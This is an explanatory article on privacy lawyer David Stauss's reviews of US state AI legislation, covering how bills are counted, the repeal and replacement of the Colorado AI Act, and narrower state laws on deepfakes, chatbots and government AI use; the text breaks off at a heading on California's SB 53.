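# David Stauss's annual reviews of trends in state AI legislation

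## Who David Stauss is and how his reviews count AI bills

David Stauss is an American privacy lawyer who, with a team, tracks artificial intelligence (AI) bills in the fifty US states. Around the turn of the year, and again as the legislatures finish their sessions, they sum up which bills passed, which failed and what they expect next. The reviews come out as blog posts, newsletters, webinars and podcasts, mainly for companies that want to know which rules they will soon have to follow. Congress has passed no broad law on AI, so for now many of those rules come from the states. Since late 2024 the reviews have covered a shift from broad laws against discrimination by AI systems, the first of which was the Colorado AI Act of 2024, to narrower laws on subjects such as chatbots.

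Stauss is a Denver lawyer who advises companies. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a large US law firm, announced on 31 July 2025 that he had joined it as a partner. The firm said he advises clients on privacy and AI laws and defends them when regulators investigate. He previously co-led the privacy and cybersecurity practice at another firm, Husch Blackwell, and edited its privacy law blog, Byte Back.

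According to the same announcement, he also helped draft Colorado's legislation on data breaches and information security in 2018, as an outside expert for the state's attorney general. In 2022 and 2023 he served on the work groups for Connecticut's data privacy act and for its amendments on children's privacy. In 2024 he joined a multistate work group on AI regulation. So he reports on a process he has taken part in, and he has worked with some of the lawmakers whose bills he follows.

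James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, led the AI work group, which matters most here. In December 2024, Stauss's newsletter reported that the group had more than two hundred members, lawmakers of both parties from over forty states. But Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored the Colorado AI Act, put the number at about 30 legislators in Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), a podcast episode that Troutman Pepper Locke released on 8 January. He may have meant the people who attend the meetings, which he said take place every two weeks.

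Stauss appeared on the same episode and defended the group, which he called "much maligned", by pointing to the history of privacy law. After California passed its consumer privacy act, other states started from different models and definitions, and he thinks it close to a miracle that the resulting laws work together at all. He said the idea behind the work group was "let's not do it the hard way again". It was meant to bring interested lawmakers together early, let industry and civil society teach them, and have them agree on basic definitions, starting with the definition of AI.

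He also said he favours regulating "very specific discrete issues that address concrete harms", which is close to the trend his reviews report. This preference could affect what he chooses to stress, but it is no reason to doubt him on whether a bill passed, which anyone can check. But he also praised the drafting of Colorado's broad law as thoughtful, so he is hardly a campaigner against the older approach.

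### The reviews from 2024 to 2026

Stauss said in Regulatory Oversight's *AI State Regulatory Frontiers* (2026), a podcast episode of 5 May 2026, that his practice has tracked privacy bills for seven years and added AI bills about three years ago. Husch Blackwell's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists blog posts, including updates on AI legislation from February and March 2024. On 11 December 2024, Stauss and three other presenters reviewed the whole year in a one-hour webinar, Husch Blackwell's *Analyzing the Current U.S. State AI Regulatory Landscape* (2024). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Ever-Increasing State AI Laws and Regulations* is an article distilled from a Husch Blackwell presentation, apparently this webinar. Both cover what the states did in 2024 and what to expect in 2025.

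The first issue of Byte Back AI (2024), a weekly newsletter that grew out of the blog, appeared twelve days after the webinar. The first two issues were free. From 6 January 2025 the newsletter went only to paying subscribers, who got news of the week's bills, summaries of hearings, a chart of every bill on the tracker and a special feature, often a close reading of one bill. Stauss shared the work with a colleague, Fred Sager, and they gave a webinar for subscribers on 18 February 2025. Byte Back AI (2025) describes it as an overview of the hundreds of bills introduced by then.

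Two other items from 2025 are closer to reviews of the session. On 29 March the newsletter posted what it called an "evergreen" summary of the year's new AI laws. In early May Stauss alone recorded a webinar for Byte Back on the privacy and AI laws that had passed during the session or would soon take effect. The last issue listed on his author page at Byte Back AI is dated 21 July 2025, ten days before his new firm announced his arrival.

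The work became free to read again at Troutman Pepper Locke. The firm's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) reviewed the first month of the 2026 sessions. The firm also published a numbered series of weekly posts, including *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), the seventh, on 2 March. By the eighteenth, which LexBlog (2026) carried in May, legislative activity had slowed enough for the team to merge its AI and privacy posts. A webinar, *U.S. Privacy and AI Law Update* (2026), was also part of the firm's coverage. The copy of the January review on the legal news site JD Supra names only the firm as its author, so the two podcasts are a better guide to Stauss's own views.

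### How a bill becomes an entry

A bill can enter the tracker before the legislature that will consider it has met, because many states let lawmakers file early, or "prefile". Texas members had prefiled fifteen bills dealing with AI by the time the first Byte Back AI came out, three weeks before their session opened. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for its clients, reported in its *Weekly Updates* on 20 November 2026 that over 30 AI-related bills had been prefiled in Texas for the session that opens in January 2027. An early entry may contain very little. In December 2024, for example, California's SB 7 was a placeholder with no text.

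Other entries are bills introduced in an earlier year. Most legislatures work in two-year cycles, and a bill still pending at the end of the first year usually carries over into the second without being refiled. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), most states were in a 2025–2026 cycle, but New Jersey and Virginia were in a 2024–2025 cycle.

Then the bill goes to a committee, which can amend it, approve it or let it die. Much of each weekly update covers committee votes. In the twelfth update of 2026, on LexBlog (2026), Hawaii's SB 3001 cleared a second House committee after amendment and a Tennessee bill did the same in the Senate. A bill that passes the full chamber crosses to the other one, where much of the process starts over. Legislatures often set a deadline for crossing; California's in 2026 was 29 May. Nebraska has only one chamber, so its bills never cross. The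 update reported instead that one Nebraska bill had reached "enrollment and engrossment", a procedural step before the final vote.

A bill that both chambers have passed goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. This can take months. New York's legislature passed the LOADinG Act, on state agencies' use of automated decision systems, in June 2024 but didn't send it to the governor until 9 December. She had until 24 December to act, or the bill would have become law without her signature. She signed it, as the second issue of Byte Back AI (2024) reported. For six months, then, the LOADinG Act could appear on an accurate list of bills passed but not on one of laws enacted.

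Sessions also differ greatly in length. Utah's 2026 session was due to close on 6 March and California's at the end of August, so in early February Utah's lawmakers had about a month left to pass bills and California's had almost seven months. Only 46 legislatures met that year. Those of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only in odd-numbered years, so a count in an even year includes no bills from them.

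### The count of 1 February 2026

The January 2026 review shows how much a single total can hide. The team was tracking 300 AI bills on 1 February. Around 130 had carried over from 2025. The review adds that 240 of the 300 were either new or had moved in some way since the start of the year. The rest follows by subtraction:

- 300 − 130 = 170 bills were new in 2026.
- 240 − 170 = 70 carried-over bills had moved.
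- 130 − 70 = 60 carried-over bills had not moved at all.

These figures are all approximate because the 130 is approximate. Still, more than two-fifths of the total came from the year before, and a fifth of the total was inactive. Someone who read only that lawmakers were considering 300 bills after one month might well assume that all 300 were new.

One proposal can be two bills, because in several states a member of each house files the same text, creating a pair of companion bills. The review reports that Washington's committees had advanced six AI bills, but its list reaches six only by counting two companion bills on chatbots separately. The team puts each bill under only one subject, so its count of 51 chatbot bills leaves out broader bills that also regulate chatbots, such as Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights. The review acknowledges that 51 is therefore too low.

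### What the team stopped counting in 2026

The figure of 300 also reflects a narrower definition than the team used in 2025. The team now tracks bills that can directly or indirectly affect private-sector developers (organisations that build AI systems) and deployers (organisations that use them in their business). It dropped bills on government use of AI, insurance, work groups, education and legal settings. It also dropped bills on people's name, image and likeness, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), sexual material including child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

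Stauss gave the reason on the May podcast: the team had cut the list to "what companies I think really need to be thinking about". That makes sense for a lawyer with corporate clients. He described tracking bills, which takes up his nights and weekends, as "a fool's errand in some regards", and he advised companies to build a general programme for responsible AI instead of chasing each new state law. For a reader who wants to know how much the states legislate on AI, though, the change removes a great deal. Of the 136 AI laws that MultiState had counted for 2025 by 21 November, 65 dealt with deepfakes and another 19 placed duties only on the public sector. Together that is about three-fifths of the laws, under two headings that the team no longer follows. (The share among bills introduced may be different.)

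The published totals for February 2025 and February 2026 cannot show whether lawmakers' interest in AI rose or fell, because the two were counted differently and at different points in the legislative cycle. Byte Back AI was tracking over 300 bills in more than 40 states on 17 February 2025, and the total a year later was 300. The 2026 figure leaves out whole subjects that the 2025 figure included, which lowers it. It also includes about 130 bills carried over from the year before, which raises it, whereas in early 2025 most states had just begun a new cycle and had little to carry over. Texas, Montana and Nevada, all busy in 2025, were not in session in 2026. The totals are not detailed enough to determine which effect is larger.

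The later totals are also hard to compare. Byte Back AI's *State AI Bill and Regulatory Tracking Plus Much More* (2025), the newsletter's subscription page, puts the number of bills introduced in 2025 at over 400. On the May 2026 podcast, Stauss said "about 500", with around 20 legislatures already finished for the session. The 400 figure covers only part of a year, while the 500 figure uses the narrower scope and may include carried-over bills.

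### Other trackers' totals

Several other organisations count state AI bills, and their totals lie so far apart that they can seem to describe different countries.

| Tracker | Year | Bills | Laws | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husch Blackwell | 2024 | nearly 500 | no total | "AI-related" bills |
| MultiState | 2024 | 635 | 99 | very broad |
| MultiState | 2025, to 21 November | 1,136 | 136 | very broad |

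For 2024 the gap is modest. The Husch Blackwell team's figure of nearly 500 bills is about 135 below MultiState's 635 (634 in MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*). The most likely explanation is that MultiState defines AI bills more broadly. Its definition combines the interests of hundreds of clients and includes self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, study committees and budget items for AI education. A privacy lawyer would have no reason to follow much of this.

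For 2025 the differences are much larger. MultiState's final totals for the year were 1,208 bills and 144 laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033 bills, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 159 AI laws for 2025 and, separately, 37 on data centres. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found only 210 bills, in 42 states. By October, governors had signed eleven of the bills that bear directly on the private sector, and nine more awaited their decision.

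Gluck and her co-authors work for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation that, according to Rodriguez, originally moderated the multistate work group. They looked for bills likely to create duties for companies, so they left out bills that mention AI only in passing, bills that change criminal law (including many deepfake bills), and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce investment and public education.

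Most of the disagreement about how many AI laws the states passed in 2025 comes from different definitions of an AI law. MultiState counted 144, seven times the Forum's 20. By its count, though, only 28 of those laws place a duty on private developers or deployers. That year-end figure is close to the Forum's 20, which dates from October, when some decisions were still to come.

The Forum's scope is the closest to the one Stauss's team adopted in 2026, and the two descriptions use almost the same words about direct and indirect effects on the private sector. But they don't cover all the same bills. Gluck and colleagues kept bills on government use if they would also bind companies that sell to government, and these made up about 30 percent of their 210. The Troutman team dropped government use. The Forum left out housing, while the team's pricing category includes bills on the algorithms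 landlords use to set rents. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the difference between the Forum's 210 bills for 2025 and the team's 300 for February 2026 as growth, even setting aside the 130 bills that had carried over.

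## What became of the broad bills against algorithmic discrimination

In December 2024, the first issue of Byte Back AI reported that three members of the multistate work group were moving ahead with AI bills, in Connecticut, Texas and Virginia. Colorado had passed its own law that May. Two years later, none of the four states has such a law. Connecticut's bill died twice, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill, Texas enacted a much weaker version of its bill, and Colorado repealed its Act before it took effect.

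### How the Colorado AI Act would have worked

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the use of an AI system results in unlawful unequal treatment of, or effects on, a protected group. A company can cause it without meaning to. For instance, a program that learns from a company's past hiring choices may rank women lower if the company used to favour men.

The Act's main duties applied only to "high-risk" systems. According to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, these were systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. A decision was consequential if it had a significant effect on someone's access to work, housing, health care, insurance, education, loans, legal services or essential government services. A program that scored loan applicants was therefore high-risk, unlike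 a spell-checker.

Developers and deployers of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. That is close to the ordinary standard of negligence, and on its own it tells a company little about what to do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* explains how the Act filled the gap. It listed specific duties, and courts would presume that a company which performed them had taken reasonable care, unless someone showed otherwise. A deployer had to:

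1. adopt a risk management policy and carry out a yearly impact assessment, covering the system's intended uses, foreseeable risks of discrimination, data and known limitations;
2. tell people, before the decision, what the system was for, what kind of decision it would affect and what right they had to opt out of profiling;
3. explain the decision afterwards, and let people correct wrong data and appeal;
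4. notify the attorney general if it discovered that the system had caused algorithmic discrimination.

Developers had to document risks and limitations for deployers, and they too had to report discrimination to the attorney general. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so private parties could not sue under it, although existing discrimination law still applied.

### The dispute over the Act

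Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations about its effect on innovation, and a state task force then considered amendments. Byte Back AI summarised the task force's meeting of 20 December 2024, where two of the organisations that spoke wanted opposite things.

The Colorado Technology Association, an industry group, said it shared the law's goals but found the Act's central definitions too vague for companies to know whether they were covered. It wanted people to complain to the attorney general instead of appealing to the company, so that the attorney general could look for patterns of bias and companies would avoid the cost of isolated cases. It also wanted the law to include a right to cure, as an earlier version of the bill had, so that companies could fix a violation before any penalty.

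The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, liked the Act's breadth and its impact assessments but thought companies would exploit every loophole. It objected in particular to the exemption for trade secrets because it thought companies routinely apply that label to regular business practices. It also wanted local district attorneys to be able to enforce the law.

*Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, an August 2025 article from IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, quotes Stauss as recalling that critics first attacked the Act as "an incredibly business-friendly bill". Start-ups and venture capitalists turned against it almost immediately after it passed, he said, because they thought it would hurt innovation. The first criticism is understandable, since the Act included no private right to sue and gave companies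 that followed its procedures a legal presumption in their favour.

### Connecticut, Virginia and Texas

Senator Maroney's SB 2 in Connecticut passed the state Senate in 2024 but stalled in the House after the governor threatened a veto. The 2025 version also passed the Senate but never reached a House vote. According to IAPP's review of the 2025 sessions, that version was much broader than Colorado's law because it combined rules on automated decisions with transparency duties for other kinds of AI.

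Connecticut did pass a law in 2026, SB 5, but its rules on automated decisions mainly cover employment. Arnold & Porter note that employers can't use the automated tool as a defence against a discrimination claim. Courts may count anti-bias testing in an employer's favour, though the law doesn't require it.

Virginia's HB 2094 got further than Connecticut's SB 2, passing both chambers in 2025. IAPP describes the bill as similar to Colorado's law but with fewer requirements. The governor still vetoed it that March, calling it "burdensome" to the industry.

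Texas narrowed its approach before the final votes. Representative Giovanni Capriglione circulated a draft bill on high-risk AI systems in October 2024 and filed it as HB 1709 on 23 December. The second issue of Byte Back AI reported that it borrowed in part from Connecticut's SB 2. In 2025 Texas instead enacted HB 149, known as TRAIGA, which has a short list of bans in place of the high-risk framework. It prohibits developing or deploying AI to incite self-harm or crime, to make intimate deepfakes of minors or to break existing discrimination law, and it bars government from using AI for social scoring.

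The most important cut was to liability for unintentional discrimination. According to Arnold & Porter, a discrimination claim under TRAIGA requires both intent and an adverse outcome. The hiring program that learned to rank women lower would probably not meet that test if nobody had designed it to do so. The Colorado model was largely a response to this kind of accidental discrimination.

TRAIGA does give companies a reason to keep records. The attorney general can ask for documentation of a system's data, evaluations and monitoring after release. A company that finds its own violation through internal review can avoid prosecution, but only if it substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Other companies have 60 days to fix a violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

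### Colorado's delays and the court case

Two of the Act's original sponsors, Senator Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, introduced amendments as SB 318 on 28 April 2025, shortly before the session ended on 7 May, as the National Law Review noted. BCLP's *Proposed Amendments to the Colorado AI Act* explains that the bill would have limited algorithmic discrimination to uses of AI that violate existing discrimination law. The bill would also have given companies more time to comply, but it never came to a vote. Stauss told IAPP that one reason was a dispute between developers and deployers over which side should answer for the uses of a model after its release.

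Polis called a special session in August to address the Act and a budget gap of nearly $1 billion. Rodriguez first proposed a thirteen-page replacement that included joint and several liability, under which an injured person could recover the full amount from either the developer or the deployer. A deal seemed near on Sunday 24 August, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*, but it fell through. Two days later the legislature only moved the Act's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A post on LexBlog blamed the failure on lawmakers, advocates and "a fractured technology and business lobby".

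On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the Colorado AI Act. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists the company's grounds as free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. According to Gibson's summary (2026) in *xAI v. Weiser*, the challengers argued that companies facing liability for disparities would adjust their systems until the results matched across demographic groups. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, its first move against a state AI law under the president's December 2025 executive order.

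A magistrate judge halted enforcement on 27 April without deciding whether the Act was constitutional. The attorney general had agreed to the pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that, under the order, companies would face no penalty for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's coming request for an injunction.

### The replacement

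In mid-May, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It repeals the 2024 provisions and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology", which does not have to be AI.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Covered technology | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
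| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | Existing discrimination law applies |
| Internal checks | Risk policy and yearly impact assessments | Three years of records |
| Before a decision | Notice of the system's purpose and the kind of decision | Notice that the system is in use; a prominent public posting is enough |
| After a decision | Explanation, correction, appeal | After an adverse outcome: explanation within 30 days, correction, human review |
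| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to cure |

The human reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and look at the primary evidence, and may not default to the system's output. But deployers must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right of correction covers facts, not scores or predictions, so a rejected borrower can correct a wrong income figure but not the credit score itself.

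The new law also settles how developers and deployers share liability, which they had disagreed about in 2025. In a discrimination case, courts divide fault between them, and a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, except that a developer may do so when the deployer departs from the intended use.

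In *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, Stauss told Duball that the bill "removes many of the hallmarks" of the original. The hallmarks he named were the references to algorithmic discrimination, the general duty to disclose that people are dealing with an AI system, and the notices to the attorney general. He said the bill leaves "limited rights in narrow circumstances". Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said he was not happy that the new one was less comprehensive.

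Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls the new law "far from a deregulatory measure". That is a fair description of the law's scope, since it can cover conventional scoring software and has no exemption for small deployers. Stauss's description of the duties is more accurate, because a deployer no longer has to look for bias before someone complains. The legislature also gave the attorney general's department just $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

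As Stauss also said in May, the number of companies the law covers will depend heavily on the phrase "materially influence". Under the statute, a system's output must affect the outcome and be more than a minimal factor in the decision. Cody Barela, a Denver lawyer, suggested in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) that makers of hiring tools might say their products only organise applications. Byte Back reported that the attorney general proposed two alternative tests for the phrase in August. A revised draft of the rules followed on 6 October.

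The two camps of December 2024 have continued their argument, now over these rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower test and at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The privacy advocacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

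The new law still faces legal risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg Government that "there's really nothing to litigate now", because the law lacks the diversity language that xAI contested. He may well be right about the main free-speech claim, but the order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days to seek an injunction after Colorado adopts final rules, including rules for a replacement law. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, also wrote in a proposed policy statement that the new version "poses many of the same concerns" and that federal law may override it. The proposed statement doesn't suspend the law, so companies still have to prepare for January.

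### Why the broad bills failed

Most of the failures came too early for the federal executive order to have caused them. Connecticut's bill first failed in 2024, Virginia's governor vetoed its bill in March 2025, and Texas had narrowed its bill by that April. The change of administration in January 2025 may have encouraged opponents in Virginia and Texas. In Colorado, Polis had invited amendments when he signed the Act. The dates support the conclusion of a 2026 LexBlog analysis that business pressure and the governor's working group produced most of the change, while federal action sped up the last stage.

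Governors had more influence on what became of these bills. One threatened a veto, another vetoed a bill, and Colorado Governor Jared Polis convened the group that negotiated the replacement. Two of the three are Democrats, so party alone doesn't explain their resistance.

Industry opposition mattered, and trade groups urged Colorado to drop its audit requirements. But businesses were divided, which helped keep the original Act in place through 2025. The final bargain removed the most expensive duties, which fits the complaint about cost. It fits the complaint about vagueness less well, since the replacement depends on phrases such as "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable". As the Future of Privacy Forum suggests, a start-up may prefer an uncertain risk of liability to a detailed programme that it must pay for in advance.

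### Similar duties in privacy law

The decline looks smaller if regulations and privacy laws are counted along with AI bills. Gluck and colleagues found no law as broad as Colorado's in 2025, but they found similar duties in amendments to Connecticut's privacy law (SB 1295), in New Jersey's rulemaking and in California's new regulations. Gluck and colleagues add that many of these efforts began before the Colorado AI Act, so they developed alongside it more than they grew out of it.

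California's rules are the most important. The state's privacy agency began formal rulemaking in November 2024, over objections that it should leave the subject to the legislature, and finalised the rules in 2025. Their requirements for automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's replacement law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two in *A view from DC*. Before using a system for a significant decision, a California business must explain how the system works and what happens to people who opt out. It must also offer an opt-out or, in some cases, an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Colorado's law has no such opt-out.

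But the California rules cover fewer systems. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, and only when technology substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a bank's lending decisions if the loan officer understands the software's score, considers the other evidence and has the authority to decide differently. Colorado's law covers the same bank if the score materially influences the officer's decision.

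Provisions for notice, access and appeal have survived in several states, but the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination has not. California's separate civil rights rules come closest to that duty in employment, because employers can use evidence of a bias audit to defend themselves against a claim. Some lawyers call this a "backdoor mandate". Stauss's newsletter compared drafts of both sets of California rules in its first issue. State agencies wrote both sets, so a count of bills leaves them out.

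## Narrower laws on deepfakes, chatbots, government use and frontier models

While the broad bills failed, states kept passing AI laws about particular uses and harms. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report from June, Levy (2026) described lawmakers who had backed away from wide-ranging bills and returned with more targeted ones. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) described the same shift, centred on chatbots.

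The change was already visible in the laws of 2025. MultiState sorted the 136 AI laws in its November count into four groups.

| What the law does | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | 48% |
| Places duties on private developers or deployers | 26 | 19% |
| Places duties only on public bodies | 19 | 14% |
| Creates no duties (e.g. sets up a study group) | 26 | 19% |

By the end of the year, MultiState had counted 67 deepfake laws. Even the laws that imposed duties on private parties were mostly narrow. Of the 26 in the November list, 21 covered a single industry or use, such as health insurance reviews, rent-setting software or food delivery.

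The groups overlap a little. Texas's SB 441 requires websites and apps that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request. This is a duty on private companies, but the law isn't among the 26, so that count is probably slightly too low.

### Deepfakes

Most deepfake laws restrict what people can do with AI and contain few rules on how companies should build or run it. The most common target is sexual images made without the subject's consent. Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025), a law firm's list of enacted laws, summarises several. Colorado's SB 288 lets victims sue someone who discloses an intimate image of them that AI created or altered. Texas's SB 441 lets victims sue people who produce, solicit, disclose or promote such material. Another Texas law makes it a crime to possess obscene images that appear to show a child,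 including images made with AI. Some laws cover non-sexual deepfakes too. Texas, for example, made people liable for losses from scams that use AI-generated media.

A few of the laws apply to companies whose tools or services make deepfakes possible. Texas's HB 581 covers websites that let the public create artificial sexual material harmful to minors. These sites must verify users' ages, and an app for making such material may use only the face and body of an adult who has agreed to it. Under California's AB 621, services that keep a deepfake pornography business running are liable if they knowingly or recklessly help it disclose the material.

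Stauss's newsletter at first covered deepfake bills briefly. Its second issue, in December 2024, mentioned two Washington bills on synthetic depictions of minors and a Missouri bill to label political advertisements made with AI. His team dropped the subject in 2026. That matters little to most of the team's clients, since a bank or a retailer doesn't have to do anything to comply with a ban on making fake pornography. But a company that offers an image generator does have to consider laws like HB 581, which the team's weekly posts would no longer cover.

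### Chatbots

In its January 2026 review, Troutman Pepper Locke used "chatbot" for bills about AI that interacts directly with people, and it distinguished three types. A companion chatbot acts as a user's friend or partner. A consumer chatbot deals with customers, and a health care chatbot gives medical or mental health information. Laws of 2025 already covered each type:

- California's SB 243 and a New York law regulate companion chatbots.
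- Maine's LD 1727 prohibits using a chatbot in commerce in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business clearly discloses the truth.
- Utah's HB 452 stops mental health chatbots from selling what identifiable users tell them. They must also disclose that they aren't human, and label any advertisement in a conversation.

SB 243 is the most detailed of these laws on companion chatbots. According to MultiState's summary, operators must say clearly that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexual content. Customer service bots, video game bots and voice assistants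 are exempt.

New York's shorter law requires operators to have safeguards for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. The attorney general can seek civil penalties. Byte Back AI's special feature on 31 March 2025 covered a New York bill on AI companions that the state Assembly had just passed. The rules became law that May as part of a budget bill, which made them easy to miss in a list of bill titles.

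Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Nebraska were the first states to add chatbot laws in 2026. Washington's bill on companion chatbots, HB 2225, came out of committee in January. Troutman Pepper Locke reported Oregon's SB 1546 and Idaho's S 1297 in its update of 6 April. Nebraska's governor signed the Conversational AI Safety Act (LB 525) on 14 April, and the firm counted it as the fourth chatbot law of the year.

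The team stressed the enforcement of Oregon's law, which contains a private right of action with statutory damages. Users can sue the company themselves and recover an amount set by the statute. The Colorado AI Act was broader but left enforcement to the attorney general, so a company with a popular chatbot may have more to fear from Oregon's law than it had from Colorado's.

Two of the four states have Republican governors and two have Democratic ones. In January the team noted that both parties were filing bills on chatbots and pricing despite the president's executive order against state AI laws, "perhaps signaling that they believe those are safe areas to legislate". Governors of both parties did sign chatbot bills in the spring, which gives the idea some support for chatbots. In January there were more bills on pricing (62) than on chatbots (51), so the number of bills on a subject is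 a poor guide to which will pass first.

Bills on consumer chatbots may be harder to pass than bills on companion chatbots. In April, one California committee unanimously approved AB 1988, which amends the state's existing chatbot law, but split 9–4 on AB 1609, which regulates customer service chatbots. This is only one committee, but the difference makes sense because many more businesses use customer service chatbots than sell companion chatbots.

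Rules on health care chatbots are also hard to count, because some are in bills whose titles don't mention chatbots. A Maine law signed on 13 April, which the team listed under health, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public, including through AI.

### Government use

Byte Back AI divided New York's LOADinG Act, on state agencies' use of automated decision systems, into three parts.

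As signed, the Act's main provision barred state agencies from using such a system for certain functions unless a person continuously reviewed its work. The reviewer had to be trained, understand the system's risks and limits, and have the authority to change its decisions. The rule applied to public assistance benefits, anything that materially affected a person's rights, safety or welfare, and rights protected by statute or the constitution. The definition of a system was broad enough to include ordinary rule-based software, but it excluded spell-checkers, calculators and similar tools.

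Agencies also had to carry out an impact assessment before using a system, and again every two years or after a material change. They had to send it to the governor and legislative leaders thirty days before they started using the system. If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system. On this point, New York's rules for its agencies were stricter than Colorado's 2024 law, which required companies to take reasonable care.

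The last part protected state workers. Use of a system could not lead to dismissals, shorter hours or lower pay, and agencies could not transfer employees' existing or future duties to a machine. Read literally, the ban on transferring duties would prevent most of the savings that usually lead an organisation to automate. In February 2025 New York enacted a further law, which according to Steptoe's summary covers disclosure of automated employment tools, a state inventory of AI systems and employees' bargaining rights.

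Kentucky followed with SB 4 on 24 March 2025. In Byte Back AI's *Kentucky Enacts Far-Reaching Bill on State Use of AI*, Stauss called it "perhaps the nation's most far-reaching law" on a state's use of AI. He found it striking that Republicans had led the bill in a year when their party was pushing for deregulation. He wrote that the bill borrows from the Colorado AI Act and Vermont and Connecticut laws on government AI.

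The Kentucky Legislature's statute, *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, clearly borrows from Colorado's. It requires Kentucky's technology office to set standards that prohibit an agency from using a high-risk system to make a consequential decision unless the agency has a risk management policy. The policy must identify, mitigate and document potential bias, and follow a recognised framework such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Companies fought much the same concepts in Colorado, but there was less resistance in Kentucky, where only the state had to follow them.

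Other parts of the statute go beyond high-risk systems. A committee keeps a central registry of generative and high-risk AI and runs an approval process. Agencies must post a clear disclaimer when they use AI to make a decision about a citizen or business, to inform a decision, or to produce information the public can read. When AI makes an external decision about a citizen, the agency must explain how it used AI and how much humans were involved, and offer a way to appeal a consequential decision.

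Stauss seems about right to call it only "perhaps" the most far-reaching. It covers more uses than the LOADinG Act did, even a web page drafted with a chatbot. But it is weaker on the protections that matter most to the person affected. Human review depends on "the use case and potential risk", and the section doesn't require an agency to stop using a biased system or protect state jobs.

SB 4 also touches private companies. The disclaimers must include information about how outside AI products work, such as the documents developers publish about their systems, and the technology office's annual report must list the outside developers and contractors submitted for review. A developer that wants Kentucky as a customer should expect questions about its product. So some of the government-use bills that Stauss's team no longer tracks can affect developers indirectly. (SB 4 also lets election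 candidates seek an injunction against the sponsor of a deepfake of them.)

### How SB 53 grew

California's SB 53 began as a much smaller bill than the one Governor Gavin Newsom signed. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, after Newsom had vetoed his more demanding bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024. A Senate committee heard SB 53 that spring, and Byte Back AI listed it on 31 March with the label "whistleblower protections".

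The label was accurate at the time. In early July the bill still dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, according to Bennett's (2025) *Analysis of SB 53*, written for an Assembly committee. The Senate had passed that version 37–0. In June, a group of experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto published its final report. Wiener then proposed adding transparency duties for developers, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, reported in July. Amendments of 5 September added the full Transparency in Frontier AI Act to the bill, according to the California Legislature's (2025) Senate floor analysis. The Senate passed the final version 29–8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

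So a company that read only the March entry would have missed most of the law. Any tracker that describes a bill in two words has this weakness, which is a good reason to publish weekly.

### What SB 53 requires

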